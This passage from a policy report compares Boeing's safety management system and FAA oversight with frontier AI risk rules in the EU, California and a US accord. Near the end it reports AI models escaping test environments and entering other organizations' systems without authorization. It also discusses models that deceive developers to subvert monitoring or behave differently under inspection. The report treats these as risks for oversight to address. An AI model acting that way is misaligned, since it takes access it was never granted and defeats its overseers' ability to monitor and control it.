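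Rework hours can also fall because inspectors miss more faults, leaving technicians with fewer to fix. Boeing says the FAA has agreed to the indicators and that they guide decisions about raising production. Managers therefore have a reason to want low numbers, even though the same numbers are used to detect danger. There is no sign that anyone has manipulated them. The FAA could guard against manipulation by comparing rework hours with faults that its own inspectors or the airlines find later. If both fall, the improvement is probably real.

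Much of the remaining data measures activity. Boeing had simplified more than 5,500 installation plans by its 2026 sustainability report and more than 10,000 by its late July update. Shorter instructions are probably useful, given the problems a 50-page one led to, but the number of simplified plans does not show whether mechanics now make fewer mistakes with them.

### The rise in Speak Up reports

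Boeing reported that employees submitted 220 percent more Speak Up reports in 2024 than in 2023, or 3.2 times as many. In 2025 the number was nearly four times the 2023 figure. Roughly three-quarters of the growth came in 2024, the year of the accident, and the number rose by at most a quarter in 2025. It did not fall when public attention faded, which is some evidence that publicity alone was not responsible.

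Boeing says the increase reflects growing trust. When the company reported an earlier upturn in May 2024, AirInsight's *The Daily Boeing* (2024) asked whether the culture was changing or employees were reacting to the accident. Factories may also have had more problems to report. Or employees may have started raising concerns through the official channel instead of with their managers, as the Expert Panel wanted, in which case Boeing has better records but has not necessarily learned of any new concerns.

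Boeing probably has data that would help clarify this. For its separate ethics channel, it publishes the number of requests for an investigation (4,624 in the year to October 2025), the number with enough information to investigate (3,324), and the share that investigators substantiated (42 percent). It also tracks how many people report anonymously. The same figures for Speak Up would be far more informative than the total. A falling share of anonymous reports would suggest growing trust, while more substantiated reports about the same kind of fault could point to a problem in the factory.

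Ruhmann told a conference in Montreal in November 2026 that employees who feel heard, respected and protected will report "over and over and over again", according to Reuters. If he is right, the share of people who use Speak Up a second time would be a good measure of trust. Boeing could calculate that share among people who give their names.

### The return of certification authority

Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual aircraft is safe to operate. Boeing employees in the ODA used to issue these certificates on the FAA's behalf. The FAA took the work back for the 737 MAX in November 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in February 2022 because of production problems.

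FAA officials first tried to return the authority in August 2023. The official who drafted the request told the inspector general's auditors that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had improved steadily. But the auditors analyzed the FAA's 737 inspections and found that the average number of issues per aircraft had grown by 0.091 a month from December 2020 to July 2023, a total increase of nearly three. Inspectors may have become more thorough, so the aircraft were not necessarily worse, but the data did not show an improvement. When the auditors asked what criteria Boeing had to meet, the FAA could not produce any. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the door plug came off.

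The FAA (2025) let Boeing resume certifying some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 29 September 2025, with Boeing and the agency issuing the certificates in alternating weeks. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that production quality findings over the previous eight months had been comparable in Boeing's weeks and the agency's. Boeing regained full authority to certify aircraft of both models on 20 July.

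Having Boeing and the FAA inspect in alternating weeks is a sensible way to test whether Boeing's inspectors are as strict as the FAA's. FAA managers had told the inspector general that undue pressure was most likely at the final inspection, because the certificate is the last thing Boeing needs before it can deliver an aircraft. They also said they could not judge Boeing's efforts to reduce that pressure until its employees resumed the work. If Boeing managers had pushed those employees to overlook faults, Boeing's weeks should have produced fewer findings than the FAA's, but apparently they did not.

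The comparison has limits even for this purpose. Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would compare their results with its own, and may have been more careful than they will be in three years. The FAA has not published how many aircraft or findings it compared, or how close the numbers had to be to count as comparable. The trial began one day before the FAA's target date for setting measurable criteria, and neither announcement lists any criteria.

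The comparison has very little value as a test of the SMS because it compares the inspectors, and the aircraft certified in both kinds of week came from the same factories under the same SMS. Suppose the factory leaves ten faults on each aircraft and each group of inspectors finds eight. If the SMS fails and the factory leaves 20 faults, each group might find 16. The two groups' findings would be comparable in both cases, even though the number of faults had doubled.

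The FAA also cited eight months of "consistent production quality" but gave no figures, so the quality could have been consistently good or only mediocre. Even a good result would not show whether the SMS was responsible, because Boeing had also changed its training, inspections and work instructions and was under close FAA oversight.

Final inspection is a poor way to find hidden faults. Only FAA employees could certify a 737 MAX in 2023, so one of them must have certified the aircraft that later lost its door plug. By the end of production, the cabin wall panels covered the place where the bolts were missing.

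The trial might also include too few aircraft to test how well inspectors find rare faults. If one aircraft in 1,000 had a fault as serious as the missing bolts, there would be about a 74 percent chance that none of the 300 aircraft in the trial had it. The trial would then provide no evidence of how well inspectors find such a fault.

There is still a good argument for the FAA's decision, because the agency said returning the certificates would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, study trends and assess the SMS. An inspector who sees a mechanic working around an open door plug can do more good than one who examines the finished cabin. The benefit depends on the FAA using the freed time this way.

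The inspector general reviewed 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had passed on to the FAA. The agency had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average. Boeing had cut the time it took to notify the FAA of new allegations from almost six months to within seven days, but it still left out details that the agency needed.

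### Where Boeing stands under Part 5

Boeing has submitted its implementation plan for the mandatory SMS. It describes the plan as the actions it will take to move from the voluntary system that the FAA had already accepted. Public information about the formal process more or less stops there:

| Step | Public position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Boeing submits a plan | Done, according to Boeing |
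| FAA approves the plan | Not stated by Boeing or the FAA |
| FAA verifies that the required processes exist | No result announced |
| FAA evaluates whether the system works | No result announced |

The missing approval is probably a gap in the published record, because FAA teams normally review a plan within 60 days and should have given a first answer on this one long ago. The last two steps are not late, because Boeing has until May 2027 to finish implementing the system. The FAA said in July 2026 that it would continue to assess Boeing's SMS and safety culture, which suggests it had not yet reached a conclusion.

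Boeing had told the NTSB to expect the SMS to be fully integrated on its production lines in about 2025, but it has not announced that this has happened. In his 2025 report Ruhmann wrote of speeding up adoption of the SMS "far beyond our engineering function", which suggests that until then it had been used mainly in engineering. In July 2026 Boeing said that it was still maturing the SMS and driving improvements deeper into daily operations. A later annual report might have shown whether integration was complete, but in October 2026 Boeing's page for the safety officer's report still carried the 2025 edition, with some updated highlights.

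The FAA accepted all 53 of the Expert Panel's recommendations in September 2024, according to the agency's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Forty-four were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The agency said it was tracking each one to completion. A public list of those it considers complete would resolve many of the questions that Boeing's summaries leave open.

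The NTSB concluded in 2025 that Boeing needed accurate and continuing data about its safety culture to implement the mandatory SMS and integrate it with the quality system. Recommendation A-25-22 asks the FAA to convene an independent panel to review that culture. The FAA's public statements do not make clear whether it has done so. In both of its announcements about Boeing's certificates, the agency promised that its own staff would observe the company's safety culture, but it did not mention a panel. Inspectors who visit every week may learn a lot, but employees might speak more freely to a panel that does not regulate their employer, and the panel could also examine how the FAA's behavior affects the factory.

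On 9 November 2026, Boeing's airliner business said it would cut 5 percent of its workforce to match a more gradual increase in output, Reuters reported. The next day, Ruhmann warned against relying only on dashboards and reports for safety information.

The job cuts are an obvious subject for a safety risk assessment, since the NTSB criticized Boeing for never assessing the loss of experienced workers before the door plug accident. Cuts to office staff may have little effect on production, but if experienced mechanics take the chance to retire, Boeing could recreate the conditions of 2022. The employee proficiency indicator should help show which is happening, but Boeing has not published a figure for it.

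## What the Boeing case shows for AI developers

Governments have begun to ask the companies that train the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, to manage risk formally across their organizations. Researchers who propose systems for doing this often cite aviation as an example. The Boeing case cannot show whether an SMS would make AI safer, because Boeing is only one company and research has not settled whether an SMS makes even aircraft safer.

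The case can still warn AI developers about mistakes that aren't specific to aircraft, but each lesson applies only as far as conditions at an AI company match Boeing's. If a regulator accepts a manual before anybody works by it, the acceptance is poor evidence of how people work in either industry. Other aspects of the case, such as the 50-page instruction on removing parts, depend on how a factory operates.

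### What developers have promised or must do

Some academic proposals come close to an SMS. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adapts practices from nuclear power and aviation. A developer would identify risks, compare them with thresholds, reduce those that exceed them, and make clear who is accountable. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) offers a way to find hazards. In STPA, analysts map who controls what and ask how each decision could cause harm if somebody made it wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. They might ask what would happen if a manager approved a model before the test results arrived. The method is useful for AI because it doesn't need failure rates, and the field has few of them.

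*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025) proposes adding safety cases to the policies that AI companies already publish. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices.

The European Union has gone furthest in turning such ideas into detailed duties. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose AI (GPAI), and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, according to the European Commission, and the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify the serious risks, estimate them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add protections and assess the risks again.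 This is nearly the same loop as in Part 5. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) puts most of its duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law lists ten subjects the framework must address, including risk thresholds and internal governance, but lets the company decide what to do about each. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result "foundational but limited" and asks whether a law based on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

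ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard for AI, comparable to ISO 9001 for quality. SE-ML's *Establish Organizational Structures for Responsible AI Governance*, a guide for software teams, describes the standard as making organizational structure a formal requirement. The standard covers leadership, risk assessment, staff competence, internal audits and corrective action, so it nominally includes all four SMS components. But a company chooses which of its activities the system covers, so a certificate might apply to a customer service tool and provide no evidence about whether a new model could help somebody build a weapon.

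On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then.

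The accord is much less binding than Boeing's first SMS, which was also voluntary. Boeing faced a financial penalty if it broke its 2015 settlement. President Trump called the accord morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### How these measures compare with an SMS

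| SMS component | EU code | California law | US accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Framework with criteria for acceptable risk; named responsibilities; adequate resources | Published framework; governance practices that the company chooses | Minimum internal standards; board committee |
| Safety risk management | Full assessment before release and after major changes | Thresholds, assessments and protections that the company defines | Controls that monitor models during training and deployment |
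| Safety assurance | Monitoring after release; incident reports; yearly review of the framework and adherence to it | Incident reports; yearly framework review; anonymous channel for some employees | Internal checking team; outside auditor |
| Safety promotion | Healthy risk culture, with staff surveys as one possible sign | Notice of whistleblower rights | None |

Safety promotion is the component most often missing. Neither California's law nor the accord requires a company to train staff in its safety system. Boeing's SMS was also weak in this area.

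Part 5 also requires a company to put one accountable executive in charge, which none of the three measures does. A company can satisfy the EU code by having the executives who run research or products manage the risks, while another executive, who runs neither and so has some independence, monitors them. An advantage of a single accountable executive is that everyone knows who decides when these executives disagree.

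California's reporting rule for AI developers covers only some near misses. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the incidents the state defines involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

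According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Such cases would probably fall outside California's definition unless the models also used that kind of deception. Yet an SMS should connect four similar events and trace them to a common cause. The EU code is better on this point because signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks and review their frameworks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the White House task force had also told AI companies to report incidents.

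California's law guarantees its anonymous channel only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no such responsibility may not qualify, and an outside contractor would not. Boeing left a similar gap when it excluded Spirit's contractors from Speak Up. But the law also requires monthly updates to anyone who uses the channel, which addresses a common complaint about Speak Up.

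Companies' own policies vary too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave them low scores on criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published the frameworks they had promised.

### Accepting a system before anyone uses it

The FAA accepted Boeing's SMS six months before it became operational and did not check it regularly afterward. The accord's timetable could produce a similar result. Companies are to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who reports in February 2027 could confirm that the standards exist, but could hardly know whether staff follow them. A company might also ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be reviewing its own work.

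The EU code separates two questions that FAA acceptance blurred: whether a company's framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. Signatories must assess both at least once a year after releasing a model, including any departures from the framework and the reasons for them, but they do this assessment themselves.

In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only if someone discovers the violation. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits of compliance from 2030, according to the California Assembly, which wanted to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement, and a developer must only describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far they were involved.

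AI companies may be easier to check than a factory. Investigators never learned who opened the door plug, whereas a computer can automatically record who started a training run and which tests ran before a release. An auditor could pick three recent models and compare the dates of their test results with the dates of the decisions to release them. This would be much better than copying the FAA's wait of 12 to 18 months between verifying a system and evaluating it, because a developer that releases a model every four months would release three or four more in that time.

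### Counting courses instead of understanding

Boeing counted how many people completed its SMS training but didn't measure whether they understood it. California's law allows a similar mistake, because a developer can inform covered employees of their whistleblower rights by sending a written notice once a year and making sure they acknowledge it. An acknowledgment, such as clicking "I have read this", is even weaker evidence of understanding than finishing a course.

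The EU code suggests a better measure. It lists as one sign of a healthy risk culture an anonymous survey showing that staff understand the framework, know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so. The Expert Panel asked Boeing for something very similar. But the code gives the survey only as an example, so a company could comply without doing one.

AI developers have an easier task than Boeing, because far fewer people train, test and release frontier models than build airliners. An interviewer could ask most of these people what test result would stop the next release and who would make that decision. Those who know the launch date but not the result are in much the same position as the Boeing employees who knew their production targets but not their safety targets.

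### Running several systems at once

Boeing kept its older safety processes alongside the SMS, and employees struggled to tell them apart. Some of the conditions for the same problem already exist at AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own safety policies before the EU code and California's law existed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Anthropic then published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025.

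A company with two documents may still have one safety system, and there may be good legal reasons to keep the documents separate. The danger is that an engineer with a worrying test result will not know where to report it. The result might be a "systemic risk" under the EU code and a matter for the company's internal team under the accord, but not a "catastrophic risk" in California. The threshold there is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

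Some of the duplication is avoidable. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, draws on both the EU code and California's law in a single document for a hypothetical developer. A company would still have to connect that document to its everyday security and engineering work. Boeing had failed to make the equivalent connection between its quality system and its SMS.

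### Supervisors who lack the training

The FAA inspectors the NTSB interviewed knew aircraft factories but had no training in overseeing an SMS. People who supervise AI companies may need to learn about both the technology and the management system.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism seems fair. Desai adds that technical evaluators understand how models behave and professional auditors understand controls and evidence, but neither skill is enough to assess everything.

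In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review them and publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027. The law does not require the office to employ AI specialists. If its reviewers mainly plan for earthquakes and wildfires, they may not recognize an important report.

### Decisions that nobody treats as safety decisions

Boeing had no detailed procedure for identifying which business decisions affected safety, and it never assessed the risk of replacing experienced workers with new ones. An AI developer faces similar risks when it announces a launch date before testing is finished, moves computing power from safety tests to a product, or loses much of a testing team.

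The EU code covers some of this. Management must check whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A signatory must also review its framework early if it has reason to believe that the framework will no longer be adequate or that staff will not follow it. Losing half the testing team should probably count as such a reason. The code also treats pay and other incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking as a sign of a healthy culture, whereas Boeing's bonus formula gave executives little reason to put safety first.

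California's law is narrower. It requires the framework to explain how the company reviews risk when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, but it does not mention budgets, staffing or launch dates. The accord's controls concern the models themselves. Under either, a developer could carefully assess every model without assessing the risk of a budget, staffing or scheduling decision that leaves its assessors too little time.

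### Where AI differs from aviation

The most obvious difference is the regulator's power. The FAA can refuse a production certificate, and it has limited Boeing's output and taken over the final certification of its aircraft. Neither California's law nor the accord requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Boeing's SMS remained immature even under a much more powerful regulator, so a voluntary system at an AI company deserves less trust at the outset.

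*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how aviation kept strict fixed requirements central to aircraft design and certification as it moved toward SMS from the late 1990s through the 2010s. A factory inspector can compare a joint with an approved drawing, but AI has no equally settled standard for what a safe model looks like. The EU code requires developers to specify how they intend a model to behave, which helps, but each company writes its own specification. An SMS at an AI developer would therefore have to cover some of what design rules cover in aviation.

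The lack of accident data makes risk harder to estimate. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, there is about a 90 percent chance that 1,000 tests would miss it. If customers then gave the model a million such tasks a day, it would do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day. Aircraft engineers face rare failures too, but they have decades of records on similar parts. For a harm that has never happened, such as a model helping to create a new biological weapon, a developer has to rely much more on judgment. The EU code allows for this by permitting a rating such as "moderate" or "critical" in place of a number. The FAA's sample matrix also permits such ratings, but a manufacturer can usually find some data to base them on.

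AI models also change much faster than aircraft. The EU code generally requires a company to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, and to complete a full new assessment before it releases a deliberate change that undermines the earlier safety argument. A developer would repeat the safety management cycle far more often than Boeing does, which could give it more practice or encourage staff to copy the last assessment and change the date. Auditors are starting to adapt. Desai describes a new service from the accounting body AICPA and the AI certification body AIUC that retests AI agents every quarter.

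Another difference is that an AI model could behave differently when it is being inspected, which a loose joint in an aircraft can't do. California lawmakers took this possibility seriously, and the state's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. Ordinary safety assurance assumes that the thing under inspection is passive, and AI developers can't rely on that assumption.

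### Whether the model transfers

Supporters of borrowing aviation's safety practices tend to see AI companies as beginners. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* attributes the frameworks' low scores to the field being young compared with industries that developed their practices over decades. On this view, developers should adopt what already works elsewhere and improve it with experience. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also favors bringing the two fields closer, but finds unsolved problems at every stage of risk management.

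*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites an essay in which Ryan Greenblatt argues that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if powerful AI arrives soon. Boeing's record gives his argument some support. The company committed to an SMS in 2015 and said in July 2026 that it was still maturing the system, even though its main products changed little in that time.

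The comparison with Boeing may be too pessimistic, because an AI developer has fewer people to reach and can build some controls into its software. The software could block a model's release until the required tests have run, much as Boeing's new door plug design will stop workers from installing the cabin wall until the plug is secure. The sceptics' argument is strongest for dangers that the tests fail to detect, because better management cannot replace a test that nobody yet knows how to design.
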